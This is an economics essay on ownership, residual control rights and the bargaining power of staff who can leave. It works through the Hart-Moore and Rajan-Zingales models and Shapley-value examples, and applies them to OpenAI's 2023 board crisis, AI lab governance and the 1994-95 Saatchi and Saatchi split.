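# Ownership rights and the power of staff who can leave: from professional partnerships to AI labs

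## What owners and boards control, and what they cannot

A company's shareholders and directors have the legal power to choose who runs it, sell what it owns and lock people out of its buildings and computers. But they do not own the staff, who in some companies account for most of the company's value. Law firms and advertising agencies are familiar examples, and frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are newer ones. Economists who work on the theory of the firm, which asks why companies exist and who should own them, have long studied how much these legal powers are worth when staff can leave.

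OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. But four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

### Powers on paper

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware corporate law applies to both. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places the business and affairs of a corporation under the direction of its board. In practice, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case the shareholders usually need one. But shareholders have no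 right to run the business from day to day, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets*, the board can propose selling all the company's assets, but the holders of a majority of the stock must approve. The board may still drop the sale after they do.

The power to exclude people comes from ordinary property law. The company owns its offices, machines and files, and whoever directs the company decides who may use them. A dismissed engineer can lose access to the building and the files the same day.

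Shareholders often fail to use even the powers they have. In a famous 1932 book, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described a separation of ownership and control in large American companies, whose many small shareholders had neither the skill nor the inclination to intervene. Their evidence was limited. Cheffins (2018), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, points out that they classed only 88 of the 200 largest non-financial corporations as under management control, and had direct evidence for 21 of those. Their description fit better by 1950, when at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies held less than one percent of their company's voting stock. Big investment institutions now own most of the shares and could in theory act together, but Cheffins finds that they mostly stay passive.

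At OpenAI, a handful of directors who could meet and vote in an evening held the power, so scattered shareholders cannot explain what happened there. OpenAI was a nonprofit, and a nonprofit has no shareholders. Its charter may give voting members the role shareholders would have. If it has no such members, the directors typically choose their own successors, and the Delaware Code lets them dissolve the corporation by majority vote. Only the state oversees them. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the nonprofit had full management control of the company beneath it, and that the attorneys general had authority over the nonprofit board's decisions. No investor could vote the directors out, and few boards have had more freedom on paper.

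In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation holds 26 percent of the equity but can appoint and remove every director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that a special "Class N" share would preserve the Foundation's control of the board even if it sold its whole stake. A party can therefore control a company while having little right to its profits.

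Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides decision-making power differently. Stokel-Walker reports that a trust appoints four of the seven directors and was designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. All these arrangements distribute formal control, meaning the legal power to decide, but they don't determine what happens if the people who build the models object.

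### Why somebody has to decide what the contract left out

Formal control would matter much less if contracts covered everything. In the summer of 1983, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart were trying to work out why one firm would buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Hart recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), that their answer began with a fact lawyers had always known, that real contracts are vague and leave out important things. Nobody can foresee every event or describe it well enough in advance, so someone must have the right to decide what the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart called this the residual control right and defined owning an asset as holding this right.

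Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant and the mine sign a long-term contract that sets the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract does not mention it. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can therefore deliver the dirty coal and charge heavily for switching, since hauling coal from another mine would cost the plant a great deal. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, the plant's owner could have ordered the cleaner coal and dismissed a manager who refused to dig it.

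Employment contracts have the same kind of gaps, but wider. No lab could write down in January which experiments a researcher should run in October, or what to do if one gives an alarming result, so somebody has to decide as the work goes along.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged this theory by arguing that parties who can foresee what they stand to gain or lose may be able to contract around events they cannot yet describe. A VoxEU column on Hart's 2016 Nobel prize calls their argument devastating, if esoteric, and credits it with turning Hart's own research away from residual control rights. The argument has limited bearing on the present question. Tirole's earlier paper with Philippe Aghion, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), considers the case in which the parties can describe every possible project beforehand. It reports that, under fairly weak assumptions, including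 that money does not sway the subordinate, the best complete contract still amounts to giving one party, possibly picked by lot, the authority to choose. Theorists disagree about why contracts leave so much open, but it is easy to observe that companies do leave things open and that somebody then has to decide.

### The asset nobody can sell

Someone who buys a coal mine gets the mine but not its manager. Hart (1989), in *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, identifies a firm with the nonhuman things it owns, including machines, buildings, cash, client lists, patents and any contracts that pass to a new owner. He deliberately excludes people because nobody can buy or sell human capital (a person's skills, knowledge and working relationships). Managers and workers own theirs both before and after a takeover. Moore (1991), in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, calls human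 capital inalienable for this reason, and treats control of physical assets as the way one person influences another.

Under the Delaware Code, any officer or director of a corporation may resign at any time on written notice. Most American employees are just as free to leave. If someone leaves in breach of a contract, a court may award the employer money, and some courts will temporarily bar the person from working for a competitor, but courts do not order people to return to work.

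Hart argues that an employer's power over staff comes from control of the assets they work with. The employer can take those assets away from an employee and hire someone else to use them, whereas a grocer's customer can only take one household's shopping elsewhere. That is why employees are more responsive to their bosses than grocers are to any one customer.

An owner's leverage depends on being able to replace the employee. In Hart's example, if the mine manager is indispensable, buying the mine is not worth much, because even as an employee she can respond to an order for cleaner coal by demanding an enormous raise, just as the mine's former owner would have done. Hart and Moore's general model of who gains power from owning what, published in 1990, implies that indispensable people should own the assets they work with.

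### Having the right to decide, and deciding

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority from real authority. Formal authority, or formal control, is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. A boss may have formal authority while a subordinate has real authority.

Suppose an executive has far too many divisions to oversee. A division manager searches for a good project, and the executive may investigate too. Let *E* be the probability that the executive learns which project is best for the company, and *e* the probability that the manager learns which one he likes best. If the executive learns which is best, she chooses it. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed manager proposes, because a blind choice could turn out worse and his favorite will probably also do the company some good. The manager's proposal therefore goes through with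 probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, he gets his way 72 percent of the time and she gets hers 20 percent of the time, even though she could overrule him whenever she wanted. In the remaining 8 percent, neither is informed and no project goes ahead. The executive may even prefer to stay overloaded, because in the model a manager who expects interference puts less effort into finding projects.

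In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from knowing more. Quitting plays no part because they explicitly assume that the boss's choices never leave the subordinate worse off than he would be with no project, so he has no reason to leave. They add that quitting would matter if the boss's preferred project hurt the subordinate badly, and a footnote mentions that a firm's wish to keep key people may affect who gets his way. OpenAI's directors faced the situation this model leaves out in 2023, when they had already made their decision but sticking to it threatened to leave the company without staff.

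Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's safety committee now has explicit authority to halt the release of a model, but that under the company's own procedure the chief executive or his designee ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. A committee in that position gains real authority by learning more about the models, but more information would do little for a board whose staff are about to leave.

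### Taking the money and changing the decision

Writers on "talent" often conflate the claim that people who can leave capture more of the money a firm makes with the claim that they can reverse its decisions. A respectable literature supports the first claim. In *When Competitive Advantage Doesn't Lead to Performance*, the management scholar Russell Coff (1999) argues that a firm's real advantage over its competitors may not show up in its results because insiders have taken the gains before they reached the investors. Economists call these gains rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. Knowledge that is specific to one firm and bound up with its social relationships is a source of rent because competitors find it hard to imitate. Employees hold this knowledge, which can put them in a strong position to bargain for a share of the rent.

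Coff's argument is about who gets the rent, which is a different question from who decides. The indispensable mine manager demands a huge raise and gets it, but she still carries out the owner's decision to produce cleaner coal.

Bargaining over money is also easier than reversing a decision. One star can negotiate pay alone, and the two sides can compromise on any amount between their positions. To reverse a decision such as the dismissal of a chief executive, a large group usually has to object to the same thing at the same time, and there are few possible compromises. High pay may even make reversal less likely, since a highly paid researcher has more to lose by leaving. A survey showing that AI researchers earn very high salaries would therefore support the claim that staff can bargain for money, but not the claim that they can reverse decisions. Evidence for the second claim has to come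 from cases in which staff opposed a decision by a board or owner and it was either upheld or reversed.

### What a lab has, and a claim to test

A frontier lab's main assets are its researchers and engineers, its model weights, its computing power, its data and its customers. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. They are stored in a file that the lab can own and lock its staff out of, as it can with its data. Labs often rent their computing power. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, traces Anthropic's supply to Google, Amazon and SpaceX, the last at $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029. Anthropic has a contractual right to use the machines, but the supplier holds the residual control rights, which cover anything the contract doesn't specify. Customers also sign contracts but can place their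 next order elsewhere, and researchers can leave at any time with everything they know.

How much the lab would lose if its researchers left depends on how much of its value they could recreate elsewhere, which may be a great deal or surprisingly little. This suggests that if the people on whom most of a firm's value depends could recreate that value elsewhere, and enough of them are ready to leave together, whoever holds formal control cannot sustain a decision those people reject. To keep this claim from being true by definition, one has to establish, before looking at who won, that they were ready to leave, using evidence such as signatures or a competitor's standing job offers. The claim is false if boards have regularly defied such groups and kept the firm's value, if staff get their way just as often when they have nowhere to go, or if investors caused the reversals that staff take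 credit for.

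## How owning assets gives power over the people who use them

An employer cannot own its staff, so its power over them has to come from the things it does own. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) explain how ownership gives it that power. Economists call this explanation the property rights theory of the firm.

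Economists such as Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson had argued that a company can avoid expensive haggling with a supplier by buying it. But nobody had explained why the supplier's former owner, who is as self-interested as before, should be easier to deal with once he works for the buyer. Grossman and Hart's answer was that the purchase transfers the residual control rights. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer and then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to have one.

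The second run will probably go ahead whoever owns the press. Grossman and Hart assume that once both sides can see what the contract missed, they bargain at no cost and choose whatever makes them the most money in total. But a printer who owns the press can refuse to print, so he gets a larger share of the gain than he would if the publisher owned it. Both know this in advance, so ownership affects how much effort each puts into the relationship before there is anything to divide. If the publisher buys the press, the publisher has more reason to invest and the printer has less. The publisher cannot fix this by promising to interfere only when it would help, because residual control rights cover the situations that nobody could describe in a contract.

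In this theory, even a client list can be an asset. Some insurance companies sell through employees and others through independent agents, and both may work on commission. Grossman and Hart see the important difference as ownership of the client list, which the independent agent has and the employee doesn't. If a company owned its independent agents' client lists and other important assets, Grossman and Hart would consider it no different from a company that called its salespeople employees.

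### The right to lock people out

In Hart and Moore's version of the theory, an owner's only right is to stop other people from using the asset. Nobody in the model gives orders. Hart and Moore list this among its limitations, but it lets them show how much of an employer's power could come from exclusion alone.

Suppose a worker can be productive only with a particular machine. She will bargain over next year's pay with whoever controls the machine, and she will be in a better position if she has become useful to that person, so she has a reason to learn this year what the owner would like her to know. If the machine changed hands, she would start learning what is useful to the new owner. The machine's owner therefore influences which skills she acquires, even though nobody has bought those skills.

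An employer can also dismiss one worker and keep the equipment and the other workers, whereas a customer who dislikes one engineer at a contractor can only drop the whole contractor. The employer's advantage shrinks if the workers will only stay or leave together.

### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

Hart and Moore illustrate the theory with a luxury yacht. A chef and a skipper can provide gourmet cruises for a tycoon. The chef must first learn a particular cuisine, which costs him 100. The service is then worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else, because only the tycoon can afford to fly to these waters. There are no other yachts nearby, so the chef can't use his new skill elsewhere. Skippers are easy to find. The three cannot sign a long-term contract, so they settle the price only after the chef has decided whether to learn the cuisine.

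Learning the cuisine is worthwhile for the group, since it costs 100 and produces 240. But suppose the skipper owns the yacht. By the time they bargain, the chef has already spent his 100 and cannot get it back by refusing to cook. He needs the tycoon, who is the only customer, and the skipper, who can keep him out of the galley. If the three split the 240 equally, the chef gets 80, which is less than he spent. He expects this, so he doesn't learn the cuisine and there are no gourmet cruises.

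If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper has nothing to bargain with, because the tycoon can hire another skipper. The chef and the tycoon split the 240 evenly, so the chef gets 120 and learning is worthwhile for him. Learning would also be worthwhile if the chef owned the yacht, because he would again have to bargain only with the tycoon.

Now suppose the skipper can also prepare in advance. At a cost of 100, he can study the history of the local islands and plan better itineraries, which adds another 240 to the value of the service. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper would have to share that 240 with the chef and the tycoon, so he doesn't prepare. Likewise, if the skipper owns it, the chef doesn't learn to cook. Both invest only if the tycoon owns it. After costs, the three are then 280 better off in total, compared with 140 if either crew member owns the yacht. The tycoon contributes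 no skill or effort, but the others can't do without him. Since they need his agreement whoever owns the yacht, making him the owner avoids adding another person who has to agree.

If one person owned a yacht's galley and another its hull, anyone who wanted to use the yacht would need permission from both. Hart and Moore conclude that assets should have the same owner if they are useless without each other. Sometimes only one asset depends on the other. Model weights, for example, are useless without computing power to run them, but that computing power has other uses.

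### Dividing the money when several people bargain

An equal split works for the yacht because any group of people can produce either all the value or none of it. In most firms, some of the staff could produce part of the value without the others. Hart and Moore use the Shapley value for these cases, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In this calculation, the parties enter an imaginary room one at a time in random order, and each collects whatever its arrival adds to the value the people in the room can produce. A party's Shapley value is the average it collects over all possible orders.

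With *n* parties, the formula for party *i* is:

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* that includes *i*, where *s* is the number of people in the group and *v*(*S*) is the money they could make using the assets they control. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 (and 0! is 1). The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which *i* arrives right after the other members of *S*, and the second is the amount *i* adds by arriving.

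Ownership affects *v* because a group can use the yacht only if it includes the owner. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef adds 240 only when he arrives last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so his Shapley value is 80. If the tycoon owns it, the chef adds 240 whenever he arrives after the tycoon, which happens in three of the six orders, so his Shapley value is 120.

People don't bargain by entering a room in random order, so theorists have looked for more realistic negotiations that lead to the same split. Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, modelled a firm in which contracts cannot commit either side to a wage or to continued employment, much like at-will employment. They linked the firm's profit to a generalized Shapley value. Later theorists found that workers who bargain early in this game do better than those who bargain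 late, but that a different procedure gives everyone exactly their Shapley value.

### An owner and two researchers

In this illustrative example, an owner and two researchers make 120 together, the owner and one researcher make 40, and anyone alone makes nothing. If the two researchers leave together, they can make 120*p*, where *p* is portability, the share of the value they could make again elsewhere.

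In two of the six orders, the owner arrives first and adds nothing. In two, the owner arrives second, joins one researcher and adds 40. In the other two, the owner arrives last and adds 120(1 − *p*), because the researchers could already make 120*p* without the owner. The owner's share is the average of these amounts, 13.3 + 40(1 − *p*), and the researchers split the rest equally.

If the researchers bargain as a single group, there are only two parties, and they can arrive in two orders. The owner adds nothing by arriving first and 120(1 − *p*) by arriving second, an average of 60(1 − *p*).

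| Portability (*p*) | Owner's share if the researchers bargain separately | Owner's share if they bargain as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.3 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 0 |

When the researchers have nowhere to go, acting together leaves them 6.7 worse off than bargaining separately. If one leaves while the other stays, output falls from 120 to 40, so each researcher can separately threaten the owner with a loss of 80. Those two threats get them more in total than a joint threat to remove all 120.

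Acting together also brings the researchers a gain that grows with portability, because they can make 120*p* elsewhere only as a pair. The gain outweighs the loss once *p* passes one third. The difference comes from the orders in which the owner arrives between the two researchers and adds 40. If the researchers bargain as one, nobody can arrive between them. In half of those orders, the owner now comes before both researchers and adds nothing, and in the other half the owner comes after both and adds 120(1 − *p*). The owner's average contribution across these orders is then 60(1 − *p*), which is below 40 when *p* is above one third.

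Segal (2003) proved a general version of this result. Two parties gain by joining forces when the other parties reduce their complementarity, meaning the extra value the two produce together compared with separately. Without the owner, the two researchers make 120*p* together and nothing separately, so the extra value is 120*p*. With the owner, they add 120 together and 40 each separately, so the extra value is 40. The owner therefore reduces their complementarity if 120*p* is more than 40, which means *p* must again be more than one third.

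In the model in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988), two groups of workers form one union if they are substitutes and separate unions if they are complements. The researchers above are complements, since the second adds more than the first. If the owner could make 80 with only one of them, they would be substitutes, and the owner could play them off against each other. Bargaining together would then help them even at zero portability, cutting the owner's share from 66.7 to 60.

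At full portability, the owner still gets 13.3 from researchers who bargain separately, although the two could make the whole 120 without the owner. The owner gets this money because it might be dealing with one researcher who has no partner to leave with. Once *p* is above five sixths, the researchers could make more by leaving together than their combined Shapley values, so the owner can keep this money only while they fail to coordinate.

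All these figures are shares of money. In the models of Grossman and Hart and of Hart and Moore, the parties always agree on the decision that produces the most total value, whoever owns the assets, so staff never need to force a reversal. But we can use the same figures to work out what each side would lose if they failed to agree. Suppose the owner insists on a decision that both researchers reject, and they leave. When *p* is 0.5, the owner loses 33.3. The researchers lose 26.7 between them, because they give up 86.7 and make 60 elsewhere. When *p* is zero, the owner loses 53.3 and the researchers lose 66.7. The owner loses more than the researchers whenever *p* is above one third.

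An owner who cares about something besides money might insist anyway. The directors of a nonprofit like the one that controls OpenAI have no claim to its profits, and they might accept a loss that an ordinary owner would not. Even if they did, the researchers could still leave.

### Where ownership is weak

The power to shut people out of an asset is worth little if they can easily get another one like it. Suppose anyone could charter a second yacht in the same bay for almost nothing. The chef and the tycoon could then do without the skipper's yacht. The chef would get his 120 and the skipper would get nothing, even though the skipper's legal rights had not changed.

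Hart and Moore accept this consequence. They argue that if a firm had no nonhuman assets, an owner's authority would have no clear meaning. "Authority over what?" they ask, since short of slavery nobody can own the workers' human capital. They suspect that their reasoning extends to intangible assets such as goodwill, but their examples are mostly things that someone can lock up.

General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, is a common example in this literature. The economist Benjamin Klein argued that after the sale, the Fisher brothers could not extract better terms from General Motors by threatening to have the whole workforce report somewhere else the following Monday. This is convincing for a maker of car bodies, because the workers could hardly have found a new factory over a weekend. It is less convincing for an advertising agency, whose staff might need only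 desks and laptops to work elsewhere.

Ownership also matters less when people are hard to replace. Hart and Moore show that if everyone is indispensable to every asset, it makes no difference who owns what, because nothing works until they all agree. In a less extreme case they consider, an asset is useless without more than half of a key group, but the group can spare a few members. The members should then control the asset by majority vote, which Hart and Moore suggest may explain why some firms are partnerships.

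How much power people gain from portability depends on how they bargain. In *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, Moore acknowledges that the theory's predictions can change radically under a different bargaining rule, as David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed in 1998. With the Shapley value, even a mediocre outside option improves the researchers' position. Under the rule that de Meza and Lockwood considered, an outside option matters only if it is better than what people would get by staying. Two researchers who bargain as one and could make 40 percent of the value elsewhere would get 84 out of 120 under the Shapley value, but only 60 under the other rule. The one-third threshold is therefore specific to this example and its bargaining rule, and nobody should expect to find it in a real firm.

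Some evidence for the theory comes from George Baker and Thomas Hubbard's studies of the trucking industry, which Hart cites as support for the idea that ownership affects investments that contracts can't cover. VoxEU gives the example of on-board computers. Before trucks had them, a trucking company could not easily tell how a driver treated a truck, which was a reason to let drivers own their trucks. Once a computer records the driving, a contract can cover it, so the theory implies that trucking companies should own more of the trucks. But studies of how drivers treat trucks can't show whether an owner could impose an unpopular decision on a group of people who are ready to leave.

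### Why firms own assets, and not the people who work in them

The chef, the skipper and the tycoon are individuals, but in practice a company would probably own the yacht. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. If ownership is meant to motivate people, it would make sense to give each asset to the person whose effort it would encourage most. Yet modern firms own nearly all the assets their employees work with.

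Complementarity may explain part of this, since assets that work together should have one owner. Holmström himself argues that whoever controls the assets also sets the terms on which anyone may work with them. He compares the firm to an island economy whose chief executive sets the rules for everyone who does business there. Those rules can include what each job covers and how the firm rewards it.

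Setting the rules centrally is useful because a reward for one task can harm work on another. Suppose a researcher divides her time between publishing papers, which are easy to count, and helping colleagues, which is hard to measure. A large bonus for papers would lead her to help less. A firm can keep the bonus small, but if she owned her equipment and sold her results, she would have a strong reason to neglect her colleagues. The course notes *Holmstrom (1999)* (2016) describe a model from the article in which an employee is the only person who uses an asset but still should not own it. In that model, weak incentives that are balanced across tasks work better than strong ones that favor a single task.

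On this view, owning the assets gives a firm's leaders a share of the money and also power over how people work. Holmström, in *Grossman-Hart (1986) as a Theory of Markets*, writes that concentrating the assets in the firm gives the people in charge the most power to organize and run it. He calls firms "far from democratic", but thinks workers keep them in check because they own their human capital and can go elsewhere. This is one reason he thinks a single firm should not own everything. If it did, workers would have nowhere else to go, so their freedom to resign would give them little protection.

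Outside investors are harder to fit into the theory. In Hart and Moore's model, an outsider who contributes nothing to production should have no control, but the model leaves out the need to raise money, which is why many firms have outside owners. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans 2025) applies the theory to a competitive market where people can buy and sell firms. Gans finds that managers who matter to a firm's performance over the long term create the firm and then sell it to outside investors. The investors then own a firm that may still depend on the manager who sold it. If she has no assets left to withhold, any power she still has must come from something other than owning assets, which is the problem Raghuram Rajan and Zingales took up.

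## How people who own nothing come to control a firm

An advertising agency can buy new desks and computers in a week, so owning them gives nobody much power. Yet some people in an agency clearly have power over others. In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, finance economists at the University of Chicago, trace this power to critical resources, which are scarce things the rest of the firm depends on. A critical resource can be a machine or a patent, but it can also be an idea, a relationship with a client or one person's talent. Rajan and Zingales call this explanation critical resource theory.

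### How the power builds up

An executive who is unusually good at winning clients picks a few colleagues to work with her, which in the theory means giving them access to the critical resource. Over several years they learn her methods, and the clients come to rely on her judgment. The colleagues and clients would now all do worse without her, so they have a reason to go along with what she wants. Her talent has therefore given her influence over her colleagues' skills and the clients' business.

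She also has more power when the rest of the firm contributes less. Suppose a colleague earns 100 a year working with her at the agency. He would earn 90 if they both moved to a new agency and 60 if she left and he stayed, so he would follow her. But if the agency's reputation and its other staff were good enough for him to earn 95 without her, he would stay.

This kind of control is not recorded in the share register. A buyer owns a machine from the day of the sale, but control over people's skills and loyalties takes years to build, through the way a firm organizes jobs, sets rules and rewards work. Rajan and Zingales therefore distinguish the legal firm from the organization, which they define as the critical resource and everyone tied to it by complementarity. The organization's boundaries can be very different from those of the legal firm.

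People who specialize around somebody else's talent come to depend on whoever has it, but Zingales (2000), in *In Search of New Foundations*, argues that those with privileged access to the talent also gain power of their own by specializing. An executive cannot quickly replace a colleague who has spent five years learning to work with her. To specialize in this way, colleagues must also expect to share in future gains. Promises about the distant future are easy to renegotiate, so they look to the firm's growth prospects for reassurance. If a temporary shortage of money damages those prospects, people may stop investing in the firm, and the harm can outlast the shortage.

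As more people specialize, they depend on each other as well as on the founder. Zingales argues that this web of specific investments, meaning effort and learning worth more inside the firm than outside it, eventually becomes the critical resource itself. A competitor with an equally talented founder could not reproduce it quickly.

### Why access can motivate people better than ownership

Owning the yacht gave the chef in the earlier example a reason to learn a new cuisine. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1997) argue that regulating access to a critical resource can work better than giving people ownership. One reason is that access gives people power only if they use it well. A researcher who joins a lab's main project has no leverage until she learns something the project needs. If she owned a machine the project needed, she could use the machine to bargain even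 if she had learned nothing.

Ownership can also discourage people from specializing. In *The Corporation in Finance*, Rajan (2012) models an entrepreneur with an unusual project and a collaborator who works with an essential asset. The collaborator decides how closely to fit his work to the project. A closer fit raises what the project earns if it succeeds, but lowers what he and the asset could earn elsewhere.

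Let *V* be what a successful project earns and *v* what the collaborator could earn by taking the asset back to ordinary work. If he owns the asset, he gets *v* plus half the difference between *V* and *v* when the project succeeds, and *v* when it fails. With even odds of success, he can expect 0.25*V* + 0.75*v*. If the entrepreneur owns the asset, the two split the proceeds equally whether the project succeeds or the asset goes back to ordinary work, so the collaborator can expect 0.25*V* + 0.25*v*. He gains equally from a better project in both cases, but he has three times as much reason to protect *v* when he owns the asset.

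In Rajan's numerical example, the collaborator's coordination with the entrepreneur is 1.06 on the model's scale when the entrepreneur owns the asset and 0.27 when the collaborator owns it. In that case, the entrepreneur also attempts a less ambitious project because she expects less cooperation. A successful project makes 3.67 instead of 4.17, while the asset's value elsewhere rises from 3.42 to 3.47. Rajan warns that this result is sensitive to his assumptions about bargaining. It also depends on the entrepreneur having picked a sensible direction for everyone to follow.

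Economists of the property rights school accept that taking assets away from people sometimes improves their incentives to invest in a relationship. Hart and Holmström (2002) make this point in *Theory of firm scope*, citing Rajan and Zingales among others.

### Outside owners, or owners who can leave

If ownership tempts insiders to keep open the option of using an asset elsewhere, it may be better for someone who does not work with the asset to own it. In Hart and Moore's model, this would waste the incentive that ownership provides. Rajan argues that an unrelated owner who leaves daily control to the entrepreneur can be a better owner than the collaborator, because the collaborator then cannot take the asset elsewhere. He also sees an advantage in shareholders having no favorite among the factions inside a firm, so outside shareholders do more than supply money.

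But according to Zingales, his work with Rajan also shows that it may be efficient to give formal control to insiders who already have a lot of power in practice, such as workers who can easily leave. If one side has legal control and the other has practical power, they may waste a great deal fighting over decisions.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny concluded the opposite in a 1997 survey of corporate governance. They argued that insiders already have a strong bargaining position because they can quit, so outside investors need the residual control rights for protection. Zingales agrees that investors need protection but replies that other kinds of contract might provide it.

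These recommendations are best suited to different kinds of firm. An outside owner is useful when a firm has a scarce asset to keep from insiders. Without such an asset, the outsider has little to withhold, and the losses from fighting the staff matter more. Rajan and Zingales (2000), in *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, predict that industries that depend on human capital will have flat hierarchies in which experienced managers either become owners or lose their jobs, much as associates do in many law firms.

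### Saatchi and Saatchi

Rajan and Zingales's main example is Saatchi and Saatchi, the London advertising agency that the brothers Charles and Maurice Saatchi founded in 1970. By 1994 it was part of a public company with Maurice as chairman. A buying spree in the 1980s had left the company with huge debts, and The Independent reported that its shares had lost 97 percent of their value since 1987. Each brother owned only about 0.5 percent of the shares, according to *Saatchi boss meets clients to head off Charles's wrath* (German, 1995).

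In Zingales's account, Maurice Saatchi proposed a generous package of share options for himself in 1994. American fund managers who controlled 30 percent of the shares were furious, and shareholders voted the proposal down at the general meeting. Saatchi left, several senior executives resigned, and together they started a rival agency that soon won some of the old agency's most important accounts. Zingales concludes that the fund managers may have thought their votes gave them control of the firm, even though much of the firm could break away.

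Newspaper reports from the time support most of this account, but not that there was a shareholder vote. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits* that the options could have been worth an estimated $7.5 million. David Herro, a fund manager at Harris Associates in Chicago, led the opposition. German (1994) reported in *Dissidents force out Maurice Saatchi* that Herro's group claimed the support of more than 40 percent of the shares and threatened to call an extraordinary general meeting if the board did not remove the chairman. Saatchi stepped down after a board meeting on December 16 and later complained to the staff that shareholders had not voted.

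Zingales wrote that the dissidents held about 30 percent of the shares, but German reported that holders of 70 to 80 percent backed the campaign and that the board consulted the large shareholders before its decision. Owners with a clear majority of the shares therefore used their legal power to remove the chairman.

The company offered Saatchi a lesser post, which he turned down on January 3, 1995. Six days later Jeremy Sinclair, who had replaced him as acting chairman, resigned along with the heads of the North American and British businesses. The Christian Science Monitor, in *A Rival Agency Is Next Chapter In the Saatchi Saga*, put the total number of departing executives at seven, and Saatchi soon announced plans for a rival agency. A Goldman Sachs analyst told the paper that the executives would not have left without somewhere else to go. The Independent quoted Sinclair as saying, "It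 seems the company has left me," and reported that the shares had dropped to 124 pence, from 156 before Saatchi's departure.

Some clients followed Saatchi to the new agency. British Airways invited the old agency, the new one and two others to compete for its account, and chose the new one, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *British Airways Gives Account to New Saatchi* (1995). The airline, whose chairman had close ties to Saatchi, stayed for ten years. Qantas, the tobacco company Gallaher, the retailer Dixons and the newspaper publisher Mirror Group also moved, according to The Independent.

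Saatchi had also asked the 40 people who worked on the British Airways account to join him. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the old agency had persuaded them to stay, but the agency still lost the account. The airline evidently cared more about Saatchi and the colleagues who left with him than about the team that did its daily work. This supports the theory's claim that relationships can be worth more than anything on the balance sheet, although the airline may also have preferred the new agency's proposal.

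### How badly the old firm suffered

The holding company, renamed Cordiant, made a pre-tax loss of £22.6 million in 1995 after a profit of £32.4 million the year before. *Cordiant posts losses in wake of Saatchi split* (Marketing Week, 1996) attributed the loss to £20.3 million of exceptional costs, including redundancies and severance payments. But trading profit rose from £44.5 million to £48.6 million. The company lost almost 6 percent of its revenue after the brothers left, and had already replaced most of it.

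The London agency was more exposed than the group. Six clients, including British Airways and the confectionery company Mars, took away an estimated £149 million in billings, the money clients spend on advertising through an agency. Yet *Tempestuous times fail to knock Saatchi from top agency position* (Marketing Week, 1995) reports that the agency's billings rose 5 percent to £309 million in the year to September 1995, and that it was still the largest in Britain. That figure understates the damage because British Airways did not move until several months into the year.

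Cordiant had to raise more than £120 million by selling new shares at 60 pence each. But it made a pre-tax profit of £41.8 million in 1996, and its shares were at 113.5 pence by March 1997, according to Stevenson (1997), in *Cordiant rewards shareholders*. Zingales's description of the firm as "severely damaged" fits early 1995 much better than 1997.

The case is therefore weaker evidence for the power of departing staff than it first appears. The owners' decision stood, and Saatchi never returned as chairman. The people who left did not take most of the firm's value with them, at least as measured by the group's revenue. The claim that owners cannot sustain a decision their key people reject applies only when those people could recreate most of the value elsewhere, so Saatchi and Saatchi does not test it. The case does show that owners can enforce such a decision, though with considerable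 losses, when staff can take only a small part of the business with them.

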